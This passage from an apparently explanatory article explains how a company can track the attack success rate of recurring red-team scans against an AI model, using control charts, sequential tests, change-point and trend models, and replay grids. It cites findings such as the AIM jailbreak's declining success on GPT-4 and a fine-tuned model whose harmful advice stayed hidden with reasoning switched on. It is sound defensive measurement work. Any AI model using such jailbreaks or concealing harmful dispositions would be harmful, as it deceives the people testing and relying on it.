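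This method needs all the p-values at once. The company has all 25 together on any one Monday, but over a year it can't wait until December to decide about January. As Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, statisticians have spent about 15 years developing methods for tests that arrive one at a time. An early one is LOND, which Javanmard and Montanari (2015) introduced in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*. The team picks small thresholds that add up to 5%, one for each future test. Before each test, it multiplies that test's threshold by one more than the number of alarms so far.

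Until the first alarm, LOND is as strict as Bonferroni. If the thresholds for 52 weekly tests add up to 5%, they average only about 0.001. The thresholds loosen after several alarms, so a team that found many real problems in spring could get false alarms too easily in autumn. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) reduces this risk by giving older alarms less weight.

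The guarantees also depend on conditions that weekly scans tend to break. The proof in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) requires the p-value of every test where nothing changed to be independent of the others. But neighbouring tests share a scan if the company compares each Monday's scan with the previous week's, and all tests share the same baseline data if it compares every scan with a fixed baseline.

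### When pooling the categories works better

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that a multilevel model can make such corrections unnecessary. Classical corrections widen the interval around each estimate without changing the estimate itself. A multilevel (or hierarchical) model moves the estimates towards each other, and the noisiest ones move furthest.

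In a simple version, the estimated change in a category is

overall change + B × (category's observed change − overall change), with B = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the category's change and τ is the standard deviation of the true changes across categories. The model estimates τ from the data.

Suppose the 200 probes are split into 25 categories of eight, with five attempts per probe. The change in one category then has a standard error of about 4.8 points, excluding the run-level noise that all categories share. If τ is 2 points, B is 0.15. If a category appears to jump by 12 points in a week when the whole scan rises by 1 point, its estimated change is 1 + 0.15 × 11, or about 2.6 points. Tested alone, the 12-point jump would have a p-value of about 0.01, but with 25 categories a jump this large occurs by chance fairly often.

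Gelman and colleagues recommend pooling particularly when the groups differ little, but security failures often affect some categories much more than others. Suppose an update makes one category 12 points worse and leaves the other 24 unchanged. The standard deviation of the true changes is then about 2.4 points, so the model shrinks its estimate of the 12-point change to less than 3 points. A heavy-tailed distribution for the true changes, which allows for a few extreme ones, would shrink the estimate less.

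For a company with many small categories, pooling gives better estimates of how each is doing, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method is safer as an alarm. Researchers also agree less about the Bayesian approach than Gelman's title suggests. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data* (2022) describes the question of repeated Bayesian comparisons as still unclear, though it also suggests hierarchical models as a possible answer.

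### Control charts

Factories have watched long series for small changes since 1924, when Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the process's usual average and two control limits, usually three standard deviations either side. A point outside the limits is an alarm. If the noise is normally distributed and the limits are right, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 points.

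For a proportion such as the ASR, textbooks usually set the limits from the binomial formula. With an average of 12% and 1,000 attempts, they are

12% ± 3 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or 8.9% to 15.1%.

The binomial limits are too narrow for the Monday scan because they leave out run-level noise. They would produce a false alarm about once in 17 scans, or three times a year. The standard deviation from the A/A scans, which includes that noise, is 1.64 points, and this puts the limits at 7.1% and 16.9%.

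The 15% from the second Monday is inside both sets of limits, though one more success would have put it outside the narrow ones.

The limits have to come from a period when nothing had changed, and then stay fixed. If the company recalculated them after every scan, a slow decline in security would also raise the centre line and might never cause an alarm.

### Laney's adjustment

Hospitals have the same problem with binomial limits. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives the weekly percentage of emergency patients in England's health service seen within four hours, over 20 weeks. About 280,000 people attended each week, so the binomial limits are only 0.12 points either side of the 95.3% average. The weekly figures range from 94.6% to 96.2%, and most fall outside the limits. The series shows no sign that anything went wrong in those weeks. Conditions vary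 from week to week by more than the binomial formula allows.

Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring that extra variation and widening the limits by the same factor. The steps are:

1. Convert each score to zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/sᵢ, where sᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ) is the binomial standard error for that scan's nᵢ attempts.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before it, and average these differences.
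3. Divide by 1.128, which converts the average difference into a standard deviation, s_z.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × sᵢ × s_z.

If s_z is close to 1, the binomial limits were fine. For the company's five A/A scans (11.8%, 14.4%, 11.1%, 12.6% and 10.1%), s_z is 2.1 and the limits are 5.4% and 18.6%. They are wider than the 7.1% to 16.9% above because the four differences between neighbouring scans happen to give a larger estimate of the noise than the ordinary standard deviation does. The advantage of using neighbouring differences is that a slow drift during the baseline period barely affects the estimate.

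Laney points out that when every scan has the same number of attempts, this chart is identical to an individuals chart, which ignores the binomial formula and uses only the scores. His adjustment becomes useful when the number of attempts varies. But it multiplies the binomial error by a constant, so it halves the width of the limits when a scan has four times as many attempts. Run-level noise doesn't shrink that way, so those limits would be too narrow. A company whose scans vary a lot in size should calculate the limits from the separate variances instead.

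### How much a short baseline costs

All of these limits treat the estimated noise as the true value. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, warns about this even for factories that first collect 25 groups of four or five measurements. The estimated standard deviation is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow.

With only five A/A scans, the limits would have to be 12 points either side of the average, or roughly 0% to 24%, to keep the chance of a false alarm on the next scan to 0.27%. This allows for the uncertainty in both the average and the noise. With 20 baseline scans and the same standard deviation, the limits would be about 6% to 18%. Until the company has about 20 scans, it should treat an alarm as a reason to repeat the scan on another day.

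### Charts that remember earlier scans

A Shewhart chart tests each scan separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the assistant's true success rate rose by about one standard deviation, from 12% to 13.6%, most scores would still be well inside the limits, but they would be above 12% more often. Two other charts add up this evidence across scans.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the latest scan a weight λ and the previous average the rest:

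new average = λ × latest score + (1 − λ) × previous average.

With λ = 0.2, a scan has a weight of 20% at first, 16% a week later and 13% the week after. Averaging reduces the noise, so the limits can be narrower. After the first few scans they settle at

centre ± L × σ × √(λ/(2 − λ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a scan. The textbook uses L = 2.938, which gives about 1.6 points either side of 12% in the example.

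The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed the centre. The company first converts each score to y = (score − 12)/1.6, the number of standard deviations above the centre. Then

C = max(0, previous C + y − k),

and there is an alarm when C passes h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the team wants to catch, so k = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. It makes the total fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. A common choice for h is 5. A second total works the same way for falls in the score, which deserve attention too, because a sudden drop can mean that the judge has stopped recognising successes.

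The table continues the invented series for six more Mondays.

| Monday | ASR | y | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 1.88 | 1.38 | 12.6% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 0.75 | 1.63 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 14.4% | 1.50 | 2.63 | 13.1% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 2.63 | 13.0% |
| 6 | 15.2% | 2.00 | 4.13 | 13.4% |
| 7 | 13.6% | 1.00 | 4.63 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 1.75 | 5.88 | 13.7% |

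No score comes near the Shewhart limit of 16.9%. The CUSUM and EWMA charts both raise an alarm on the eighth Monday, when the CUSUM passes 5 and the EWMA passes its limit, which is 13.5% at that point. The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. Its total was last at zero on the first Monday, and the seven scores since then average 14.1%.

### How long each chart takes

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of points until an alarm. The textbook gives these figures for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and for an EWMA with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. The second column applies them to the Monday scan.

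| Shift in standard deviations | Shift in the Monday scan | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 1.6 points | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.3 points | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4.9 points | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart needs about 44 scans, while CUSUM and EWMA need about 10. The choice between CUSUM and EWMA hardly matters. The Shewhart chart is the quickest for large shifts, so people often run it alongside a CUSUM, according to the textbook.

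The table counts scans, which can be far apart. Ten weekly scans take two and a half months. Ten quarterly scans, the interval Microsoft suggests for high-risk agents, take two and a half years, and by then the assistant will probably be a different product.

A false alarm every 465 scans is also an odd target for a weekly chart, since it means one about every nine years. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives the best EWMA for several false-alarm rates. With one false alarm per 500 scans, it takes 10.2 scans on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation. With one per 100, or about one every two years of weekly scans, it takes 7.0. Most security teams would probably accept the extra false alarms to catch such a shift about three scans sooner.

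If all the noise came from within a scan, the company could make more attempts per scan and keep an ordinary Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci point out that the EWMA remains useful for detecting small shifts when part of the variation is between points, as in many chemical processes. The same applies to the Monday scan because it has run-level noise.

After the company fixes a problem and restarts its chart, it can begin the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. The total then starts halfway to the alarm threshold, so a failed fix triggers an alarm sooner. According to the textbook, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

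These charts assume that the amount of noise stays the same. If the provider's service becomes less stable, the scores will scatter more widely and cause alarms even though their average hasn't changed. The textbook recommends a second CUSUM for the size of the deviations, but it takes about 34 data points to detect a 32% increase in the standard deviation.

### Charts for language models

Researchers have begun to recommend such methods for language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines an alarm time,

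τ = the first t at which W_t > b,

where W_t is any statistic calculated from the results so far and b is a limit chosen to control false alarms. The CUSUM and the EWMA both fit this definition. The paper also mentions control charts for groups of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn, drift or meet attackers who adapt. An assistant that learns from its customers would raise the same difficulty. Its success rate could move away from the baseline without anyone having changed it, and the company would have to decide whether to call that normal.

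*Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures* (2025) reports test results, though for factual reliability rather than security. Its method builds one network of facts by fixed rules and another with a language model, and raises an alert when the two differ by an unusual amount. The researchers applied it to nine models at three points in time, which is enough to show that models differ but not how often the method would raise false alerts over a year. The alert threshold also adjusts to recent data, so a slow enough decline in reliability could raise the threshold and avoid triggering an alert.

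### Looking as often as you like

Suppose the supplier updates the model between the first two Mondays, and the company wants to know whether the new version's true success rate is still 12%. Every week, it recalculates the average across all scans of the new version so far. It wants to stop as soon as the 95% interval excludes 12%.

An ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only for a single check at a time chosen in advance. If nothing has changed and the company checks the interval after each of 50 scans, it will exclude the true value at least once about 32% of the time. With unlimited checks, it is certain to exclude the true value eventually.

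A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each scan, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The company can look every week, stop when it likes or carry on after an unclear result. For normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, one such sequence after t scans is

average ± σ × √{ [(t + ρ)/t²] × ln[(t + ρ)/(0.05² × ρ)] }.

The constant ρ sets the number of scans at which the interval is narrowest compared with an ordinary one. The table uses ρ = 1.4, which suits about 12 scans, and σ = 1.64 points.

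| Scans of the new version | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.2 points | ±6.5 points |
| 4 | ±1.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| 12 | ±0.9 points | ±1.4 points |
| 52 | ±0.4 points | ±0.7 points |

After the first few scans, the confidence sequence is about 60% wider than an ordinary confidence interval, so the company needs roughly two and a half times as many scans to reach the same width. For a single planned comparison, the company could avoid the extra scans by fixing the number in advance and waiting until they are finished to look at the results, but in practice people check a security dashboard before three months have passed.

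An e-process does the same for tests. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets each week against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the company can reject the claim at the 5% level, however often it has looked.

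To bet on a rise of one standard deviation, the gambler multiplies the money each week by

e^(y − 0.5),

where y is the same standardised score as in the CUSUM. Starting with the second Monday, the gambler has $4.0, $5.1, $13.8, $13.8 and then $62 on the sixth Monday, which is past $20.

The logarithms of these amounts are exactly the CUSUM totals in the table. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is this gambler's winnings on a logarithmic scale, with the money topped up to $1 whenever it falls below. The top-ups remove the lifetime guarantee, and a CUSUM will always give a false alarm eventually. But they also help it detect a late change sooner. A gambler without top-ups loses money in quiet weeks, and after 20 of them typically has less than a hundredth of a cent. If the assistant then became weaker by one standard deviation, reaching $20 would take about another 26 weeks. An e-process like this one,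 without top-ups, suits a change with a known date, such as an update, while a CUSUM is better for a change that could come at any time.

Neither method is valid if the noise estimate is badly wrong. A company with five A/A scans can't rule out that the true standard deviation is twice what it assumed. If it were, the bets would no longer be fair, and the gambler's expected money would grow by a factor of about 4.5 with every scan even if nothing had changed.

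### Dating a step afterwards

Once an alarm has gone off, someone will want to know when the change happened. A change-point method tries every possible date. For each one, it averages the scores before and after and calculates

G = [n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × (average after − average before)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scans on each side. The best estimate is the date with the largest G.

Suppose the company combines its five A/A scans and eight Monday scans into one series of 13. G is largest for a step between the first and second Mondays, with an average of 12.0% before and 14.1% after. But other dates fit nearly as well. If all 12 possible dates were equally likely beforehand, the best-fitting date would have a probability of about 35%. The date one scan earlier would have about 16%, and the next four dates would have about 32% combined.

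More scans will help the company estimate the size of the step more precisely, but they won't help much with dating it, because only the scans close to the step contain information about when it happened. How precisely the company can date the step therefore depends mostly on how large the step is compared with the noise.

The usual p-value is also wrong here, because the method picked the date with the strongest evidence of a step. A test for a step at that date alone would give p = 0.016. Multiplying by 12, for the 12 dates the method could have picked, shows only that p is at most 0.19. Shuffling the 13 scores many times and finding the largest G in each shuffle would give a better figure. The CUSUM result seemed more certain because the CUSUM treats the 12% baseline as exactly known, while the change-point method estimates it from six scans.

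A longer series may contain several steps. The usual approach is to split the series at the date where a step fits best, then search each part again. Every extra step improves the fit, even if the series is pure noise, so the company needs to require a minimum improvement before it accepts another step.

### Fitting a slope

Some changes are gradual. Attackers' methods may slowly enter a model's training data, or a team may tighten an assistant's instructions a little every month. People who see a year of scans on a dashboard are also tempted to draw a straight line through them.

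Since each attempt either succeeds or fails, the natural model is a logistic one, with terms for time, probe and scan:

ln(pᵢₜ/(1 − pᵢₜ)) = β₀ + β₁t + uᵢ + wₜ,

where pᵢₜ is the chance that probe i succeeds in scan t. The slope β₁ is the quantity of interest. The term uᵢ allows some probes to be harder than others, and wₜ is the run-level shift that affects all the attempts in scan t. Statisticians call this a mixed model because β₀ and β₁ are fixed numbers, while uᵢ and wₜ are random draws whose variances the model estimates.

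The American standards agency NIST recently recommended statistical models of this family for AI tests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions, just as we can distinguish results on these 200 probes from results on attacks in general. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that such statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods but require more assumptions. They can also show differences that an average hides. For example, the language models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but answered individual questions more consistently on one of them.

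Keller and colleagues wanted to compare models, so a company that follows one assistant has to add its own terms for time and scan. Weapons testers already use something like the scan term. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends a random term for day-to-day deviations in a system's performance, so that the results apply beyond the few days of the test. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that conventional analyses of nested test data can over- or underestimate what a model can do, and offers the multilevel HiBayES framework.

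The model's slope, β₁, is in log-odds, which are hard to picture. For a small change, the average success rate moves by roughly β₁ times the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the probes. That average is the within-probe variance, 0.042 in the example, so a slope of 0.07 per month means a rise of about 0.3 percentage points a month. Using the overall rate instead (0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106) would give a rise more than twice as large, because it doesn't account for the many probes that almost always fail or almost always work.

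### Why the scan is the unit of evidence

Twelve monthly scans contain 12,000 attempts, but they give the company only 12 pieces of evidence about the slope, because all the attempts in a scan share one run-level shift. If the last three scans happened to have high shifts, the fitted line would rise no matter how many attempts each scan contained.

When every scan has the same probes and the same number of attempts, the company can skip the mixed model and fit an ordinary straight line to the 12 monthly scores. The standard error of the slope is

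σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the average of the scan dates. For months 1 to 12 the sum is 143, so the standard error is 1.64/√143, or 0.137 points a month. With only 12 scans, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.23 instead of 1.96. The company can therefore fix the slope to within about 0.3 points a month. From the first scan to the last is 11 months, so it can't distinguish a fitted change of less than about 3.4 points from no change at all.

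To have an 80% chance of detecting a real trend, the company would need a larger one, about 4.7 points over the series.

If the company left out the term for the scan and counted only the luck in single attempts, the standard error would fall to 0.054 points a month, and a change of 1.2 points over the series would seem significant. But the company would then find a "significant" trend in about 44% of series where nothing had changed.

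More scans help, as they do for a single comparison. This table shows the smallest fitted change between the first and last scans of a year that the company could distinguish from no change.

| Schedule | Scans | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 9.4 points |
| Monthly | 12 | 3.4 points |
| Weekly | 52 | 1.6 points |

With quarterly scans, an assistant could go from 12% to 20% without a significant slope.

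The same calculation applies to claims about the 200 probes in the scan. To claim a trend for attacks in general, the company has to give each probe its own slope, which widens the interval further.

### Noise that lasts from one scan to the next

The table assumes that each scan's shift is independent of the last. But a provider's busy season might raise scores for several months in a row, so that neighbouring scores are similar. This autocorrelation makes a flat series wander up and down in a way that resembles a trend.

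If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the true standard error of the slope over 12 scans is about 1.4 times as large as it would be if the months were independent, and the smallest detectable change rises from 3.4 points to about 4.8. A company probably wouldn't notice the correlation in its own data, because an estimate of it from 12 scans has a standard error of nearly 0.3. Weekly scans are closer together, so their shifts are more likely to be related, and the 1.6 points in the table is probably too low.

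Autocorrelation also affects control charts. Laney's method estimates noise from the differences between neighbouring scans. If those scans are alike, the differences are small, so the method underestimates the noise and sets the control limits too close together.

With a year or more of weekly data, the company can estimate the correlation and include it in the model. Twelve monthly scans are too few for that, so it has to rely on its A/A pairs. If nothing has changed but scans a month apart differ more than scans two days apart, some of the noise lasts longer than a few days.

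### Steps that look like slopes

A straight line will fit almost any series that ends higher than it starts. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 12% for the first six months, then an update raises it to 15% for good. The best straight line through those 12 scores rises by 0.38 points a month, enough to count as a significant trend. The line gives a total rise of 4.2 points, when the real rise was 3. If the company extended the line, it would expect another 4.5 points next year, although the true rate will stay at 15%.

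The scores alone may not show whether an assistant changed in a single step or steadily over time. With noise of 1.64 points, 12 scans of an assistant that changed in one step favour the step over a straight line by only about 3 to 1, even before any penalty for choosing the step's date to fit the scores.

Knowing when and how the system changed usually helps more. Most changes to an AI system, such as a model update, happen on a particular day, so a step is a more plausible explanation than a slope unless the company knows of a gradual change. The company should plot the 12 points with their intervals and the dates of known changes before it fits a line. It should also fit separate averages before and after each known update. If the probes or the judge changed partway through and the company didn't link the old scores to the new ones, it shouldn't fit a single slope across that change.

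## Finding the cause of a change

The alarm on the eighth Monday is good evidence that the scores have changed, but it would look the same whether the assistant had become weaker or the judge had begun to mark more failed attacks as successes. The company has to work through the possible causes, starting with the easiest checks. Before it reruns anything, it should save the transcripts, logs and settings from both scans, since the provider may change the service again.

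### The order of checks

The first check is to repeat the scan on another day. The company noticed the 15% because it was high, so regression to the mean will tend to make a repeat lower even if the assistant really has become weaker. The company should leave out the original 15% and compare only the repeat with its baseline. The standard error is 1.6 points for one repeat and about 0.9 for the average of three on separate days. If the repeats fall back to around 12%, the rise came from either chance or a fault that has passed.

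The company next looks at the anchor probes. If they still succeed 12% of the time, the rise comes from the other probes, and the company can check whether those are new attacks or old ones that have begun to work.

The company should then list every difference between the two scans in the versions of the scanner, the judge and its instructions, the generation settings, and the target. The target has the most parts, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer covers the weights, including quantization, which stores them with fewer digits to save money. The system layer covers the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, and the rules for routing requests between models. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface that other software uses.

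Some of these changes happen without anyone editing the assistant. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a refreshed retrieval index among the causes of drift. For example, a customer-support assistant that reads the company's help pages can change when somebody rewrites one.

A change in scan results can also come from the reasoning setting, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as that share grew. The attack success rate in a company's scans could therefore jump when somebody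 turns reasoning off to cut costs, even though the weakness was already there.

Errors and timeouts are the next possible causes to check. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a gate that tests new instructions for a model and rejects any that make it less safe. The gate once rejected an update because the old version had given 1 unsafe answer in 90 and the new one 1 in 89, but the total had dropped only because a platform error had lost a row. The developers changed the gate to compare only items that it had scored under both versions, and a security team can do the same with its probes.

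Finally, a reviewer should read a sample of the transcripts that changed. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. A high share does not prove failure, because the update may have improved the outcomes, but the requests that differ are the ones to inspect. With five attempts per probe, some outcomes will differ by chance, so the reviewer should start with the probes whose success rates changed most and compare their old and new answers.

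### Scanning a reference target

Version lists only help with changes that somebody recorded. To catch the others, the company can scan a reference target (a model with fixed weights and settings) on the same days as the assistant, using the same probes and judge. An open-weight model downloaded to the company's own machine works well. If the reference target's score changes along with the assistant's, the likely causes are the probes, the judge or any serving software that both targets share.

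Let A₁ and A₂ be the assistant's success rates in the two scans, and R₁ and R₂ the reference target's. The difference-in-differences is

(A₂ − A₁) − (R₂ − R₁).

Suppose the supplier of the judging model updates it between the two Mondays, and its false positive rate rises from 5% to 8.3% on both targets. Neither target has changed. In this invented case, the scores would be:

| | First Monday | Second Monday | Change |
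|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 12.0% | 15.0% | +3.0 points |
| Reference target | 20.0% | 22.6% | +2.6 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.4 points |

The subtraction removes most of the false rise. It leaves 0.4 points because more attacks really succeed against the reference target, so the judge has fewer failed attacks to miscount as successes. A reference target with a success rate closer to the assistant's would leave less. A target that refuses everything is a poor choice because its score would stay at zero even if the judge started missing more successes.

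The reference target also adds noise. If its attempts are correlated in the same way as the assistant's, chance variation in single attempts gives the change in the reference target's score a standard error of 1.2 points. The total noise depends on the source of the assistant's run-level noise of 1.5 points. If that noise comes from the provider's servers, it affects only the assistant, and the difference-in-differences has a standard error of 2.6 points, slightly worse than the 2.3 without a reference target. If it comes from the judge and shifts both scores equally, it cancels, and the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

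When the noise comes from the provider, the reference target's own change is more informative than the subtraction. A rise of 2.6 points in the reference target, with a standard error of 1.2, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is fairly strong evidence of a measurement fault.

All of this assumes that measurement faults affect both targets alike, which may not be true. In the earlier example, the judge's list of refusal phrases lacks the updated assistant's new wording, so the assistant's score rises to 15%. The reference target still refuses in the old style, so its score stays at 20%. The difference-in-differences is three points, and the company wrongly concludes that the assistant has become weaker.

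Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The first condition is hard to meet because an update that changes a model's behaviour often changes its style too. The company can test it by having a person label answers from both targets in both scans. Several reference targets with different styles would also help, since a fault that shifts the results of only some of them probably depends on style.

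The reference target has to stay fixed, which rules out most hosted copies of open models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a public changelog showing that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model in January 2026. The company running the scans should keep its own copy of the weights and of the software that runs them.

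### The replay grid

If the target, the probes and the judge all changed in the same month, a replay grid can separate their effects. The company runs both the old and new probes against each target, old and new, then scores every answer with both the old and new judges. This gives eight scores from four scans, because both judges score the same answers. The company should run all four scans on the same days, so that a slow day at the provider doesn't affect only one of them.

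Here is an invented grid in which the whole change is the familiar rise from 12% to 15%:

| Target | Probes | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12% | 13% |
| Old | New | 13% | 14% |
| New | Old | 12% | 14% |
| New | New | 13% | 15% |

To find the effect of one factor, the company compares two scores that differ only in that factor. The new probes add one point in every comparison. The new judge adds one point on the old target and two on the new target. The new target is therefore one point weaker than the old one by the new judge's scores, but no weaker by the old judge's. More scans won't settle whether it is weaker, so someone has to read the new target's answers on which the judges disagree.

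A company that started from the old setup and tried each change separately would attribute 0 points to the target, 1 to the probes and 1 to the judge. One of the three points would remain unexplained because it appears only when the new judge scores the new target, which is why running the full grid is worth the effort.

The table shows long-run rates. In a real grid, random variation between attempts alone gives the difference between two targets a standard error of about one point, so effects this small would take several days of scans to measure. The comparison between judges is more precise because both judges score the same answers.

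"New target" may cover many changes, such as a model update, two edits to the system prompt and a new filter. Programmers find the change that broke their software by undoing half of the changes, retesting, and repeating this on the half that contains the fault. Three rounds are enough for eight changes if a single change caused the whole rise and each round includes enough attempts to detect it.

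A company can't replay probes against an old hosted model once the provider retires it. If the company kept the transcripts, it can re-score them with the new judge, which restores the first row of the grid. It can also send the old probes to the new target, so only the old target's answers to the new probes are lost. The company can then compare the two targets on the old probes, but because the runs took place on different days, the standard error must include run-level noise again.

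*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests how often models try to persuade people on harmful topics. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice during the test's design, and the earlier versions were being retired. To compare three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper therefore used a slightly older set of topics for which it already had results. The May 2025 version tried to persuade very often on extreme topics, while the June version did this much less often. A company that gets notice of a retirement should run the full grid while both models are still available.

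### Changes that providers don't announce

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. They checked the public documents of nine providers. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document a name that customers can pin to one fixed version. Only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. For example, DeepSeek has pointed the general name "deepseek-chat" to several different models since May 2024.

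Even when a scan pins the model version, the provider may change how it runs the model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describe how infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Evidence of a silent change is often weaker than it appears. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and it suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause. Ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

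*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o as an evaluator under a pinned name. In May 2026 its verdicts strongly influenced another system's preferences in eight runs, but in June the same protocol produced an effect of exactly zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large for chance, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the code that reads the evaluator's answers. Running the June code on stored answers from May would have tested for such a fault.

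### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known argument about drift began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the change wasn't secret. The paper reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at telling whether a number is prime and at writing code that runs. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

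Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, which people were mistaking for a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular one. The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can tell primes from composites.

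The revised paper tests GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Accuracy still falls, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, but the June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, and that answer is correct for half of this set. It had also stopped working through the steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that both versions were mostly guessing. The revised figures support that claim for the June version but not for the March version, since guessing would not produce 84% accuracy.

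Chen and colleagues had better evidence for their findings about code. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After they removed the text that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Software that ran the answers directly would still have failed much more often with the June version.

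Chen and colleagues also ran a small security test. They put 100 sensitive questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that casts the model as an amoral chatbot, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate fell only from 100% to 96%. GPT-4 had clearly become more resistant to AIM, but not necessarily to jailbreaks in general, because AIM was the top-voted jailbreak on a public website and OpenAI may have trained the model against it specifically.

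### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Since 2024, researchers have developed tests that detect a changed model from its answers alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the API. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. They measure how alike two answers to one prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same character, then calculate

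average likeness within the first sample + average likeness within the second − 2 × average likeness between the samples.

If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the samples gives a p-value, as in the permutation test for two scans.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from eleven of them differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive.

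Two later methods cut the cost by using only the first token of each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first tokens. These vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

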